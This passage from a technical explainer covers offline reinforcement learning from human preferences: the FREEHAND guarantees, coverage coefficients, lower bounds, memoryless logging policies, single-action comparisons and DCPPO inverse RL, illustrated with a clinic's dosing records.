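The proof first shows that the true reward is probably in the confidence set. For each wrong candidate, it divides the probability the candidate gives to the recorded labels by the probability the true reward gives them. This ratio averages 1 over all the labels the doctor might have given, because weighting it by the true probability of each set of labels leaves the candidate's own probabilities, which add up to 1. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of 1 exceeds K with probability at most 1/K. With M candidates, the probability that any of them makes the recorded labels more than M/δ times as likely as the true reward does is at most δ. Otherwise, a slack of log(M/δ) keeps the true reward in the set. For 1,000 candidates and a δ of 5 per cent, this slack is 9.9.

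Most reward classes are infinite. Zhan and colleagues cover such a class with a finite list of 𝒩 upper bounds on the label probabilities, each at most slightly too high. The average ratio can then exceed 1, but it stays below e ≈ 2.72 for any number of comparisons, so the same argument works with 𝒩 in place of M and a slightly larger slack.

Next, every reward in the confidence set has to predict the labels almost as well as the true reward does. An inaccurate candidate loses log-likelihood, on average, with each additional comparison, and its total loss grows at least in proportion to N times the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities. If it is still within the slack after N comparisons, its mean squared error is at most of order log(𝒩/δ)/N. In the clinic, where A beats B in 73.1 per cent of the observed comparisons, a candidate that predicts 70.2 per cent uses up a slack of 2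 after 1,000 comparisons. After 100,000 comparisons with the same share of wins, a prediction of 72.8 per cent also uses it up.

The slope of the link function then converts errors in probability into errors in reward. If the slope is at least 1/κ everywhere in the possible range, two reward differences that lead to nearly the same probability can be at most κ times as far apart as the probabilities. So every reward in the confidence set has a root-mean-square error of at most

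κ · √(c · log(𝒩/δ) / N)

on the reward differences within recorded pairs.

The last step carries this error over to the target policy. Write V(π; r) for the advantage of a policy over the reference under reward r, and r* for the true reward. Then

V(target; r*) − V(learned; r*)
≤ V(target; r*) − min V(learned; r)
≤ V(target; r*) − min V(target; r),

where both minima are over the confidence set. The first inequality holds because r* is in the set, so the learned policy's worst case cannot be better than its true advantage. The second holds because FREEHAND chose the policy with the best worst case, which is at least as good as the target's. What remains is the amount by which one reward in the set underrates the target's advantage over the reference. By the definition of C_r, that amount is at most C_r times the root-mean-square error on recorded pairs, and multiplying the two gives the theorem.

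The calculation doesn't depend on how well the data cover the learned policy, so single-policy coverage is enough. In the clinic, if A's true advantage over B is 1, the learned policy is at most 1 − 0.86 = 0.14 worse than A. If C's true advantage is 3, the same bound for C is 3 − (−1.91) = 4.91, which is useless because rewards differ by at most 3.

### How κ depends on the range of rewards

The constant κ is the inverse of the link function's smallest slope between −r_max and r_max. The logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens out on both sides, so its smallest slope is at the ends of the range, and

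κ = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max).

The number of comparisons in the guarantee grows with the square of κ.

| r_max | Probability that the best possible course beats the worst | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 5 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 490 million |

For the same ε, a range of 10 requires about 19 million times as many comparisons as a range of 1. Even if the clinic accepts an error ten times as large because the range is ten times as wide, it still needs about 190,000 times as many.

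Labels carry little information when the doctor almost always makes the same choice. She picks the worse course about once in 8,100 comparisons at a reward difference of 9, and about once in 22,000 at a difference of 10. A few hundred comparisons will almost certainly include no such mistake in either case, so they can't show which difference is correct.

Choosing smaller units for the reward doesn't help, because the link function fixes the units. A difference of 1 has to mean that the doctor prefers the better course 73 per cent of the time. A range of 10 therefore means that she would hardly ever prefer the worst course to the best.

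Long courses make the problem worse. If each weekly score lies between 0 and 1, r_max equals the number of weeks H, and κ grows like e^H. In the ten-week randomised trial with additive rewards, C_r² was only 5, but κ² is about 490 million if the total reward can range from 0 to 10. The guarantee can therefore be useless in practice even with excellent coverage. This growth is one reason Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons of single actions.

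The earlier linear method has the same weakness. Zhan and colleagues report that its sample size contains a factor of e^(4BR), while FREEHAND's contains e^(2r_max). Here R and B are upper limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, and BR is at least r_max. If BR and r_max are both 5, the factors are about 490 million for the earlier method and 22,000 for FREEHAND.

However, κ is a worst case, because the proof uses the smallest slope for every pair in the record. If the doctor mostly compared courses of similar quality, the slope at those pairs is close to the logistic curve's maximum of 1/4, and the labels constrain the reward much better than they would at the smallest slope. In the three-course clinic, r_max is 3, so κ is about 22, but the 1,000 comparisons of A with B still determine the difference in their rewards to within about 0.14 at a slack of 2.

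### When the transitions are unknown

Calculating J(π; r) in FREEHAND requires knowing how patients respond to each dose, which a clinic would normally have to estimate from the same records. Zhan and colleagues' FREEHAND-transition extends the method to this case.

The extended algorithm treats the transitions the same way as the reward. For each visit, it uses both courses of every pair to find the transition probabilities that make the recorded changes in the patients' conditions most probable. It then keeps all the transition probabilities whose log-likelihood is within a second slack of the best, and does the same for the distribution of patients' initial conditions. It chooses the policy with the best worst case over all combinations of a plausible reward and plausible transitions. If doctors rarely gave a certain dose to patients with kidney trouble, that dose will lead to a relapse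 under some of the plausible transitions, so the algorithm gives lower scores to policies that rely on it.

Theorem 4 adds a second error term to the bound of Theorem 1:

H · r_max · √(c · C_P² · log(H𝒩_P/δ) / N).

Here 𝒩_P is the largest bracketing number among the classes of candidate transitions. The theorem also assumes that these classes contain the true transitions. A candidate's error at a given condition and dose is the sum of the absolute differences between its next-state probabilities and the true ones. Each candidate has a ratio at each visit, which is its average error under the target policy divided by its root-mean-square error in the recorded data, with the two courses of each pair pooled. C_P, a separate coverage coefficient, is the largest of these ratios over all visits and candidates.

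The factor H · r_max comes from replacing the true transitions with the candidate's, one visit at a time. Each of the H replacements, including the initial condition, changes the target policy's expected reward by at most r_max times the average error at that visit. If a candidate predicts a 51 per cent chance of improvement at every step where the true chance is 50 per cent, its error is 0.02 each time. Over ten weeks with an r_max of 10, the bound on the change in expected reward is 10 × 10 × 0.02 = 2, a fifth of the reward range.

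The guarantee is meaningful only if C_r and C_P are both finite, but the condition on C_P is usually easier to meet. Even when the reward depends on the whole course, C_P is at most the largest step ratio between the target policy and the pooled record, because a patient's next condition depends only on the present condition and dose. The second term also contains no κ, because the learner observes how patients' conditions changed and doesn't have to infer this from preferences. In principle, a clinic could improve this part of the estimate with courses that nobody has compared, since fitting the transitions doesn't require labels, but the sample size in Theorem 4 includes only courses in labelled pairs.

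With known transitions, FREEHAND's learned policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the logging distribution. This guarantee weakens when the transitions are unknown. A policy that reproduces past treatment can then have a worst case below zero, because the algorithm evaluates it under unfavourable transitions and compares the result with the average reward of the actual records. Setting the target equal to the reference in Theorem 4 removes the first error term but leaves the second, so the learned policy may be worse than past treatment by up to the second term, which shrinks as the record grows.

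Zhan and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that is also pessimistic about transitions, which Uehara and Sun published in 2021 for ordinary offline learning with a known reward. The earlier method keeps all transitions within a certain distance of the best fit, measured by differences in probability. FREEHAND-transition instead uses the log-likelihood, which the fitting step already calculates and which is generally easier to compute.

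### From theorem to runnable algorithm

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the planning step is computationally hard in general. This is partly because there are so many policies. With ten possible conditions and two doses, there are about 5 trillion histories before the dose at the tenth visit, and a policy that depends on the whole history has to specify a dose for each one. The algorithm also has to find the worst reward for each policy, within a set that may have a complicated shape if the rewards are neural networks.

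Zhan and colleagues therefore propose a version that replaces the confidence set with a penalty, using a Lagrange multiplier β. It looks for the policy π that maximises

min over r of [J(π; r) − E r(τ) − β · L(r)],

where the average is again over the reference distribution and L(r) is the log-likelihood. A reward that explains the labels badly has a low L(r), and the penalty makes it less attractive in the minimisation. With a large β, the worst reward stays close to the best fit. With a small β, it can stray further.

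Both the policy and the reward can then be neural networks, which the algorithm updates alternately in small steps. The policy step simulates a course under the current policy and adjusts the policy towards higher reward. The reward step simulates another course, draws a reference course from the reference distribution, and picks one recorded comparison at random. It then lowers the reward of the simulated course, raises that of the reference course, and makes the recorded label more probable.

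Theorem 1 doesn't cover this version. Alternating small steps may fail to find the best policy when the networks are complicated, and the result depends on β, which Zhan and colleagues give no rule for choosing. The three-course clinic is simple enough to solve exactly. With β at about 0.04, the best randomised policy gives C to about 1 per cent of patients, the same as with a slack of 2. With β at 1, it gives C to 27 per cent. With β above about 3.7, every patient gets C, and the learner again relies on the single lucky comparison.

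There is no direct evidence on how well the penalised version works. Zhan and colleagues report theorems but no experiments, in both the 2023 preprint and the version published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They believe the approach can be practical for preferences because a similar penalty worked in ordinary offline learning. In 2022 Rigter and colleagues used one to turn Uehara and Sun's theoretical method into a practical algorithm, which performed well on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. But the D4RL data include rewards, so this result doesn't show whether a learner can recover rewards from comparisons.

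## How much coverage comparisons of whole trajectories require

The number of comparisons in FREEHAND's guarantee grows with C_r², which can be as large as the trajectory coverage coefficient C_tr. An ordinary offline learner, which observes a reward at every step, needs only the step coefficient C_st to be small. Zhan and colleagues argue that this gap is inherent in the problem, calling feedback on whole trajectories "intrinsically harder to learn than stepwise feedback". But papers from 2025 and 2026 prove guarantees in terms of C_st for comparisons of whole trajectories. The results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how the recorded doctors chose their doses.

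### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a course of treatment has two visits. Half the recorded patients get a full dose at the first visit and a half dose at the second, and the other half get the reverse. Their condition stays the same throughout. For the policy that gives a full dose at both visits, C_st is 2, because at each visit half the recorded patients get a full dose.

In the first of two possible worlds, a full dose is worth 1/2 more than a half dose at each visit, and in the second it is worth 1/2 less.

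| Course | Reward in the first world | Reward in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| Full, full | 1 | 0 |
| Full, half | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half, full | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half, half | 0 | 1 |

The record contains only the two middle rows. In both worlds the doctor is indifferent between any two recorded courses, so each of her labels is a coin flip. We couldn't tell the two worlds apart even with a million comparisons, although the best policy in one is the worst in the other.

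A policy that gives m full doses on average earns m/2 in the first world and 1 − m/2 in the second. Its shortfalls in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. If FREEHAND's reward class includes both worlds and it uses the record as its reference, it gives one full dose on average and falls short by exactly 1/2 in each world, which is the best worst case any algorithm can achieve.

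Replacing comparisons with exact scores for whole courses would not help, because every recorded course scores 1/2. Scoring the two visits separately would resolve the question with data from one patient.

The problem disappears if an independent coin flip decides the dose at each visit. All four courses then appear equally often, and C_st is still 2. In five out of eight pairs, the two patients have received different numbers of full doses. The doctor tends to favour the patient with more full doses in the first world and the patient with fewer in the second. After 100 comparisons under the logistic link, the wrong world has the higher likelihood only about 1 per cent of the time.

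In intermediate cases, coin flips decide both doses for a fraction q of the patients, and the rest get one full and one half dose as before. C_r is then 1/√q for the policy of two full doses. If coin flips decide the doses for only one patient in a hundred, C_r is 10, and FREEHAND's guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons as it would if they decided the doses for every patient. C_st is 2 for every q, including q = 0, where C_r is infinite.

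### The lower bounds of 2023

Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues generalises the hopeless record. It holds for any C above 1 and any horizon of at least 2, and concerns the class of problems with additive rewards in which C_st is at most C for the optimal policy. Every learner has an expected suboptimality of at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and 1 on some problem in this class. This bound does not depend on the number of comparisons, so collecting more of them cannot lower it.

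For C of 2 or more, the proof uses courses with one half dose, at either the last visit or the one before, and full doses at every other visit. A fraction 1/C of the patients get the half dose at the earlier visit, and the rest get it at the last. In one world, a full dose at either of these two visits earns 1 and a half dose earns 0, and in the other world these values are swapped. Every recorded course therefore earns 1 in both worlds. For C below 2, the proof adds a second group of patients whose best course is in the record. Only a fraction C − 1 of future patients then belong to the group the learner cannot treat properly, so the bound shrinks as C approaches 1.

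Theorem 3 shows that in some problems where C_tr is at most C, the expected suboptimality is at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and √((C − 1)/N), where N is the number of comparisons. More data do help here, but the amount needed grows with C.

In the proof's main construction, a fraction 1/C of the recorded courses consist entirely of full doses and the rest entirely of half doses. The full-dose course is worth either slightly more or slightly less than any other course, and only pairs with one course of each kind help determine which. Suppose the difference in reward is 0.1, so that the doctor prefers the better course in 52.5 per cent of such pairs. Reliably distinguishing 52.5 per cent from 47.5 takes about 1,600 of these pairs. That requires about 3,200 comparisons in total if half the recorded courses are full-dose, and about 17,000 if only 5 per cent are.

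When the record is large, FREEHAND's upper bound depends on C_tr and N in the same way as Theorem 3's lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on that dependence in the worst case. But Theorem 3 does not show that C_tr is the right coefficient rather than C_st. In its construction, a patient who gets one full dose gets only full doses, so C_st and C_tr both equal C, and a guarantee in terms of C_st would be consistent with the theorem. The argument against step coverage comes from Theorem 2.

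### Why a memoryless doctor changes the result

Theorem 2 relies on a record that looks as if the doctor took earlier visits into account. Call a logging policy *memoryless* if the dose depends only on the patient's present condition and which visit it is. No memoryless policy could have produced the record in the two-visit example. A memoryless doctor who gives a half dose half the time at each visit would give two half doses to a quarter of her patients, and the record contains no such patient. A memoryless policy also could not have produced the courses in the proof of Theorem 2, or the record behind Theorem 3 when there is more than one visit, since the first dose in that record determines all the others.

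*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves a result that excludes such records. Its *change-of-trajectory-measure lemma* applies to any error that is a sum of one term per visit, such as the error of an additive candidate reward. If the logging policy is memoryless, the mean squared error of the total under the target policy is at most a constant times H³ · C_st times the mean squared error in the record.

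The obstacle to such a result is that errors in a candidate reward can cancel. The reward might overrate one visit in each recorded course and underrate another by the same amount. Its totals would then be right for every recorded course but wrong for a policy that combines the visits differently, as in the two-world example.

A memoryless doctor prevents this because, among patients who arrive at a visit in the same condition, later treatment doesn't depend on their past. If the error accumulated so far varied widely among these patients, later errors could not offset it in each case, and many of the totals would be wrong. So if the totals are nearly right, almost all of these patients must have accumulated about the same error before the visit and must accumulate about the opposite amount afterward.

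Each condition therefore has its own typical accumulated error, and the error at a single visit is roughly the next condition's accumulated error minus the present one's. These differences add up to about zero over a course, even if no recorded patient completed that course. For example, a candidate reward might wrongly add a point when a patient enters hospital and deduct it when she leaves. If every course begins and ends outside hospital, the candidate's total for each course is right under any policy.

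Visits that don't fit this pattern are rare in the record, and step coverage ensures that they are also rare under the target policy. The proof adds up this risk over the H visits, so it counts the step coverage ratio H times instead of multiplying the ratios together.

The lemma describes growth with the horizon, and its constant is large. The constants in the proof multiply to about 7,400, which gives a bound of about 15 million for the ten-week coin-flip trial, where C_tr is only 1,024. The lemma's bound falls below C_tr once the trial has 29 visits.

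*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models to solve mathematical problems, gives a shorter proof and a much better bound. It bounds the square of the mean error under the target policy, rather than the mean of the squared error, as the earlier lemma does. This is enough for comparing policies because the expected reward is itself a mean, so errors that average out over patients do not affect it.

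Their factor is

1 + Σ (average of d_h/μ_h under the target policy − 1),

where the sum runs over visits and d_h/μ_h is the ratio whose maximum defines C_st. The factor is at most H · C_st. In the ten-week trial the ratio is always 2, so the factor is 11, and some additive errors actually reach it.

The proof tracks the expected total error of a course as the course unfolds. At each visit, this expectation changes once the dose and the patient's next condition are known, and the change is called a surprise. Under a memoryless doctor, surprises at different visits are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up without cancelling. Each surprise involves only one visit, so step coverage is enough to bound it under the target policy too.

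The lemma also says something about FREEHAND. Suppose that rewards are additive, that the doctor behind the first course of each pair is memoryless, that recorded and future patients start in the same mix of conditions, and that the reference is μ₁. Replacing the second course's error by its average can only lower the mean squared error on recorded pairs, and the lemma then applies to the first course. The result is

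C_r ≤ √(H · C_st).

In this setting, FREEHAND's original guarantee holds under step coverage with no change to the algorithm. For the ten-week trial, the formula gives an upper bound of 20 on C_r², whose true value is 5, while C_tr is 1,024.

### Guarantees for comparisons under step coverage

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* applies its lemma to Bradley-Terry comparisons in which one memoryless policy produced both trajectories in every pair. The learner fits an additive reward by maximum likelihood, then follows the policy that is best under that reward. Because this learner is greedy, the guarantee in effect requires all-policy coverage.

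OPAC, a method from a June 2026 paper by Ren and Xie, requires step coverage of the optimal policy only. In each round, it first looks for a reward and a matching set of long-run values that explain the doctor's labels well but make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded treatment. It then shifts the policy towards doses for which these long-run values are high. After K rounds, it has K policies and treats each patient with one of them, picked at random at the start of the course.

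With n comparisons and at least n rounds, the suboptimality is at most of order

H² · √(C_st/n),

apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the comparison model. The theorem assumes an additive reward with weekly scores between 0 and 1, a reward class that contains the true reward, a Bradley-Terry model with a known scale, and pairs drawn independently from one memoryless policy. Unlike the basic version of FREEHAND, OPAC does not need to know how patients respond to each dose.

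In exchange, it requires a condition that FREEHAND does not, called *completeness*. The learner works with a class of candidate long-run value functions. For any candidate in the class, any policy and any candidate reward, the values they imply for one visit earlier must also lie in the class, at least approximately. Enlarging the class does not reliably achieve this, because each added function implies new earlier values that the class must also contain.

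The H² in the bound may understate the dependence on H for comparisons. Ren and Xie treat the comparison model as fixed and include its effect in constants defined over the whole range of total rewards, from 0 to H. FREEHAND's κ plays a similar role and grows like e^H over that range.

When trajectories are scored instead of compared and C_st is constant, the number of trajectories needed is of order H⁴/ε², and they prove that no algorithm can do better. An earlier lower bound for learners that see a reward at every visit is H³/ε², which is smaller by a factor of 10 on a ten-week course. The hard case in their proof has only two doses and no uncertainty about patients' responses, so neither the number of doses nor that uncertainty can explain the difference. It does allow a course's score to fall anywhere between 0 and H as long as it is right on average, so a single score can be very noisy.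 They don't prove a matching lower bound for comparisons.

### When the reward depends on the whole course

All of these positive results require additive rewards. Ren and Xie show what can happen without additive rewards, using an *all-success* objective that values a course at 1 if every visit succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose either a full or a half dose is right at each of H visits, and the learner has to find the right sequence using data from a trial that chose each dose by coin flip. C_st is 2. A course has all the right doses with probability 1/2^H, and a failed course rules out only one of the 2^H possible sequences. Ren and Xie prove that in problems of this kind, getting the expected suboptimality below 1/8 takes at least 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 256 for ten visits and about 262,000 for twenty. If the record showed which visits had succeeded, a few patients would be enough.

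The theorem covers records of whether each course succeeded. It also applies to comparisons, because anyone who knew both outcomes in a pair could generate the doctor's label. The label therefore adds no information beyond the outcomes, so the learner still needs exponentially many pairs.

Ren and Xie identify a class of rules for combining weekly rewards, some of them non-additive, under which the number of trajectories required stays manageable. The outcome must be computed backwards from the last visit, and each step must be linear in the outcome of the remaining visits. Two coefficients must also be moderate. The first compares differences between candidate weekly rewards with the differences they make to recorded outcomes, and it is 5,120 in the secret-sequence trial with ten visits. The second measures how much of a difference in weekly reward remains in the calculation of long-run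 values.

The outcome coefficient can be too strict, because it requires the weekly rewards themselves to be identifiable from the record. When rewards are simply added, moving a point from the first week to the second leaves every total unchanged, so the coefficient is infinite if the class allows such moves. The guarantee for additive rewards still holds, because these moves don't change any policy's expected total.

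### Which claims survive

| What the reward depends on | What the recorded doses depend on | Is a bounded C_st enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Each visit separately | Present condition only | Yes. C_r² is at most H · C_st |
| Each visit separately | Earlier doses as well | Not in general (Theorem 2) |
| The whole course | Present condition only | Not in general (all-success objective) |

Theorem 2 is correct as stated because it allows any logging distribution, but it does not show that feedback on whole trajectories always requires trajectory coverage. Zhan and colleagues write that step coverage cannot suffice without additional assumptions, "such as on the reward structure". Their theorem already assumes additive rewards, though, and the assumption that makes the difference is that the doctor is memoryless. Even then, the extra factor of H for scores suggests that whole-course feedback remains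 somewhat harder to learn from than weekly feedback.

The condition on the doctor is restrictive. She may alternate doses to limit side effects, or raise a dose because the last one did nothing. Either practice violates the condition if her notes on the patient's condition leave out the last dose. Pooling records from different doctors can also violate it. Suppose one doctor always gives the full dose first and another always gives it second. Each is memoryless, but together they produce exactly the two-world record, because a patient's first dose shows which doctor treated her.

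An analyst can make the record memoryless again by including earlier doses in the patient's condition, but this usually makes coverage worse. In the two-world record, no patient who had a full dose at the first visit got another at the second, so this change raises C_st for the policy of two full doses from 2 to infinity.

If the patient's condition is defined to include their entire history, every logging policy is memoryless, and every reward is additive, since the whole reward can be assigned to the last visit. But C_st then equals C_tr. The coverage a learner needs therefore depends on how much of the past the doctor's choices and the reward really involve. Language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time are an example of this extreme case. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* points out that their state is the text so far, so step coverage amounts to trajectory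 coverage.

### Comparing single actions

A clinic could also avoid the problem by showing the doctor one patient's condition at one visit and asking which of two doses is better, instead of having her compare two complete courses. Zhan and colleagues analyse this kind of data with a method called FREEHAND-action, which assumes additive rewards.

Their preference model is

P(second dose preferred) = Φ(Q*(s, second) − Q*(s, first)),

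where Q* is the long-run value of a dose when the best possible treatment follows it. The *advantage* of a dose is its Q* minus that of the best dose in the same condition, so it is zero for the best dose and negative for the others. Differences in advantage equal differences in Q*, and comparisons can therefore reveal them.

The algorithm fits the advantages by maximum likelihood, separately for each visit, and then gives every patient the dose with the highest estimated advantage. It uses no confidence set and does not need the transitions, because the doctor's judgement is assumed to account for future effects.

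Its coverage coefficient, C_act, is the largest factor by which the mean squared error in advantage differences can grow between the record and the optimal policy's patients. For those patients, the error compares the optimal dose with one picked uniformly at random. Since C_act is a ratio of squares, its counterpart for whole courses is C_r² and not C_r. Zhan and colleagues bound it by the product of three quantities:

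- the largest ratio of a condition's probability under the optimal policy to its probability in the record
- the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability of a dose to the probability that the dose appears first in a comparison
- the inverse of the smallest probability with which any dose appears second, divided by the number of doses.

Suppose there are three doses, the clinic picks both sides of each comparison uniformly at random, and no condition is more than twice as common under the optimal policy as in the record. Then C_act is at most 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, however many visits there are.

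The record has to cover only the conditions that the optimal policy reaches, but it has to include every dose in those conditions because the learner is greedy. This is a mild requirement, since the clinic chooses which doses to ask about and nobody has to take them. Zhan and colleagues contrast it with the requirement in the earlier analysis by Zhu and colleagues, which calls for data on the entire range of conditions.

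The guarantee relies on a *margin condition* instead of pessimism. This condition limits how often another dose is almost as good as the best one. Under the optimal policy, the probability that a given alternative is worse than the best dose by less than α must be at most (α/α₀)^β. For example, with α₀ = 1 and β = 1, a given alternative may be worse by less than 0.1 for at most 10 per cent of patients. As β grows, the condition approaches a *hard gap*, where every inferior dose is worse by at least α₀.

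Near-ties matter because a dose that is only slightly worse by Q* can put a patient in a condition the record does not cover, where her later doses may be bad.

Theorem 5 states that, with N comparisons for each visit, the suboptimality is at most of order

H · |A| · (κ_A² · C_act · log(H𝒩/δ) / N)^(β/(β+2)),

apart from factors that depend on α₀ and β. Here |A| is the number of doses, 𝒩 measures the size of the class of advantage functions, and κ_A is the counterpart of κ. The exponent determines how the number of comparisons grows as the permitted suboptimality ε shrinks.

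| Margin | Comparisons needed grow like |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1/ε³ |
| β = 2 | 1/ε² |
| β = 6 | 1/ε^(4/3) |
| Hard gap | 1/ε |

With a hard gap, halving ε takes twice as many comparisons, whereas FREEHAND's guarantee for whole courses requires four times as many. This is because the learner picks a wrong dose only if its estimate of a difference is off by at least the gap. If the gap is 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.01, the estimate can be that far off for at most 0.01/0.25 = 4 per cent of patients for any one alternative. The mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, so the bound on the share of mistakes does too. But when near-ties are common and β is below 2, the guarantee for whole courses has the better rate.

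The larger benefit may come from κ_A. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* describes the exponential dependence on the reward range as a fundamental feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Comparing single doses keeps that dependence but can make the range much smaller, because κ_A depends on the largest possible advantage rather than the largest total reward. Suppose a ten-week course can earn up to 10 points, but one wrong dose lowers the total by at most 1 point if the best treatment follows it. Then κ² is about 490 million for whole courses, while κ_A² is about 26. If one wrong dose can lose all 10 points, the largest advantage equals the largest total reward and the benefit disappears.

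### Whether people can judge single actions

The lower coverage requirement depends on a demanding assumption about the doctor. To compare whole courses of treatment, she only has to look at what happened. But to compare two doses by Q*, she has to predict how each patient would do if every later dose were the best possible one. That requires knowing a good deal about the optimal policy, which the learner is trying to find. Zhan and colleagues take this preference model from earlier theoretical work and offer no evidence that people judge this way.

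She might instead imagine her usual follow-up treatment. Suppose a strong dose this week leads to a total of 3 if a careful reduction follows, but only 1 under her usual follow-up, while a weak dose leads to 2 either way. The strong dose has the higher Q*, but she compares 1 with 2 and prefers the weak dose 73 per cent of the time. FREEHAND-action then learns to give the weak dose and loses 1 point per patient, and further labels only increase its confidence in that choice.

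Judgements like hers could still be useful to a learner that plans ahead. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that advantages relative to any fixed policy can serve as weekly rewards, because their expected sum under a new policy is how much that policy improves on the fixed one. Relative to the doctor's usual practice, which starts with the weak dose, the strong dose scores −1 and the careful reduction after it scores +2. Their sum, +1, is how much better that course is than the usual one. A greedy learner uses only the −1 at the first visit, while a planner that adds up the scores finds the better course.

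This remedy loses much of what made single-action comparisons attractive. The planner needs to know the transitions, and the theorem requires data that cover every policy. The learner also needs to know the doctor's usual dose for each condition, because comparisons show only differences between doses and the usual dose is the baseline. Finally, the doctor must have the same follow-up in mind for every comparison.

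## DCPPO: inferring rewards from a person's choices

DCPPO, short for Dynamic-Choice-Pessimistic-Policy-Optimization, needs no comparisons. It infers the doctor's rewards from the doses in her case notes and then plans with them.

A learner built only to imitate the doctor could skip the rewards and reproduce her choice frequencies. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, show that this is easier than recovering rewards. But an imitator repeats the doctor's lapses and has no basis for predicting what she would do if the clinic changed the treatment schedule. With an estimate of the rewards, a learner can plan again under the new schedule.

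### The dynamic discrete choice model

In the dynamic discrete choice model, the doctor's apparent inconsistency comes from reasons missing from her notes. For each dose a, she adds its long-run value Q(s, a) to a private term ε(a), and she gives the dose with the highest sum. The private term might reflect a patient's remark that he is travelling next week. The analyst never sees this term and treats it as random noise from the Gumbel distribution, a single-peaked curve with a long right tail. If the noise is independent across doses and visits, averaging over it gives exactly the softmax rule.

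Li and colleagues define the long-run values by

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)],  V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q(s, a).

Here s′ is the patient's condition at the next visit, γ is the doctor's discount factor, and π(a | s) is the probability that she gives dose a in condition s. V(s) is therefore the average value of the doses she gives in that condition. The expectation uses the true transitions, so the model assumes that she knows how patients respond. If she wrongly believes that a drug causes relapses, she will avoid it, and DCPPO will assign the drug a low reward.

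Kang and colleagues credit the economist John Rust with founding this literature in 1987. Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, who ran the maintenance of a bus fleet, decided when to replace engines. To test a candidate reward, Rust's method solves the whole decision problem under it and then calculates how probable the recorded choices would be, which becomes impractical when there are many states. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a shortcut. Under the softmax rule,

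Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = ln(π(a | s) / π(b | s)),

so choice frequencies reveal differences in value directly, without solving the decision problem for every candidate. DCPPO builds on this shortcut. The same approach suits many other records. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the examples of an analyst who studies customers' coupon redemptions and an engineer who watches expert helicopter pilots.

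Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choices reveal the size of the rewards only relative to the size of the noise. A doctor with twice the rewards and twice the noise would prescribe in the same way. This is harmless if the noise is equally large everywhere, because the learner then misjudges every reward by the same factor.

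### From choice frequencies to rewards

Suppose a course of treatment has two visits. At each visit, the doctor either gives a drug or stops treatment permanently, and stopping has a value of 0. Every patient who gets the drug at the first visit comes back for the second.

DCPPO first fits the long-run values by maximum likelihood, separately for each visit. If the doctor gives the drug to 80 per cent of the patients at the second visit, the drug's long-run value there is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. The value of reaching that visit is the average over her choices, 0.8 × 1.39 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.11. If she gives the drug to 90 per cent of patients at the first visit, its long-run value there is ln 9 = 2.20.

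The next stage recovers the rewards by subtracting the discounted value of the next visit from the long-run value of the present choice. At the second visit nothing follows, so the reward is 1.39. At the first visit it depends on how much the doctor cares about the second:

| Discount factor γ | First-visit reward of the drug |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1.09 |

If she thinks only of the present visit, her strong preference for the drug must come from its immediate benefit. If she looks ahead, half of that preference comes from what the second visit offers.

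In a real record, the patient's next condition is partly a matter of chance, so a single subtraction would be noisy. DCPPO therefore uses regression, which averages over similar patients. In the linear version, a vector φ(s, a) of d features describes each combination of condition and dose, and the reward at visit h is a weighted sum φ(s, a) · w. The algorithm finds the weights that minimise

Σ (φ(sᵢ, aᵢ) · w + γV̂(s′ᵢ) − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ))² + λ‖w‖²,

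where the sum runs over the n recorded patients, Q̂ and V̂ are the estimates from the first stage, and λ is a small constant that discourages large weights. This is ridge regression, and its solution has a simple formula.

Economists usually define the state value differently. Kang and colleagues use

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a),

which is ln 5 = 1.61 at the second visit, compared with 1.11 in DCPPO. The difference of 0.50 is the average private benefit the doctor expects from choosing after she has seen the noise. Counting it lowers the first-visit reward at γ = 1 from 1.09 to 0.59. Li and colleagues acknowledge the other definition and say that it would not complicate their analysis.

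The choice of definition affects whether a new policy is an improvement. Giving every returning patient the drug is worth 1.39 under DCPPO's definition, while the doctor's own choices are worth 1.11. Under the economists' definition, her choices are worth 1.61, and a fixed rule that ignores her private information would make patients worse off. A clinic should therefore know which definition applies before it overrides her.

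### Planning with a penalty

The last stage is *pessimistic value iteration*. It works backwards from the final visit and uses the estimated rewards to choose a dose for each condition, with a penalty for doses about which the record says little. The penalty is

Γ(s, a) = β · √(φ(s, a)ᵀ (Λ + λI)⁻¹ φ(s, a)).

Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the n recorded condition-dose pairs at that visit, I is the identity matrix, λ is the constant from the regression, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is large when φ(s, a) points in a direction where the recorded features rarely vary.

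The formula is simplest when each combination of condition and dose has its own feature, equal to 1 for that combination and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, the penalty for a combination that appears m times in the record is then β/√(m + 1). If β = 2, the penalty is 0.2 for a dose that appears 99 times and 1 for a dose that appears 3 times. If their estimated values are 1.5 and 2.0, their penalised values are 1.3 and 1.0, so the algorithm chooses the dose that appears more often.

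At each visit, the algorithm:

1. estimates by ridge regression how the penalised value of the next visit depends on the present condition and dose
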